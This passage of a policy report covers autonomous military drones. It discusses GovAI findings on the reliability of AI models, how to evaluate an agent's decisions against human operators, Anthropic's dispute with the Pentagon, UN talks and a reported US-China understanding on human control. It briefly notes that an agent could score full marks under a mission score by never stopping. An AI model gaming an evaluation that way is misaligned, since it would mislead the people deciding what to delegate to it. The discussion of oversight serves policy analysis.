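Developers can list most of the decisions a survey planner will face, but an agent that acts alone for hours in a war will meet situations nobody listed. Large general-purpose AI models seem better suited to those situations than a policy trained for one task, but GovAI found in 2026 that they remain brittle in unpredictable and contested environments. The larger models can make complex decisions that depend on context, but they are not yet proven to be reliable in varied conditions and are too slow for many drone tasks. Smaller models are fast enough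 but can't handle many of the complex decisions.

These limits may not last. GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will fit aboard most drones in one to three years at the earliest, if current trends in hardware and efficiency hold. The models also have to become faster and better at the task. In the meantime, GovAI expects armed forces to field less robust systems where the stakes are lower, such as in non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly forces. The survey aircraft would be a reasonable candidate for such early use.

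GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for now. It also recommends evaluating whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh real-world conditions. Such evaluations are a better basis for delegation than a mission score. Testers could give experienced operators and the agent the same cases, with the same outdated positions and missing messages, and have independent reviewers judge the decisions without knowing who made them. Stopping should be the right decision in some cases, because otherwise an agent that never stops could get full marks.

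In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the leading AI developer Anthropic, argued that the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence. For this reason, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models to power them. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts.

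Amodei's argument is about what models can do now, so better evidence could overcome it. The argument leaves open who should judge that evidence. Under the June memorandum, the government must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer with doubts about reliability would therefore have to raise them before delivery, and the military would hold the power to recall a system in use.

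### The United Nations talks and the US-China understanding

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons since 2014, and in a formal group of experts since 2017. The group's latest mandate was to settle the elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026. The talks have produced no binding treaty. They work by consensus, so a single government can block a result. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the United States doesn't support one. In 2023 it instead issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024.

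The two largest military powers may have reached a narrower understanding. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in talks that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The article adds that no written statement released afterwards recorded the agreement.

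Without a text, outsiders can't tell what would count as human involvement, which matters most when a link is lost. If approving a mission before launch is enough, an aircraft could comply while acting alone for hours, but if a person has to approve each decision, it would have to stop making decisions as soon as jamming cut the link.
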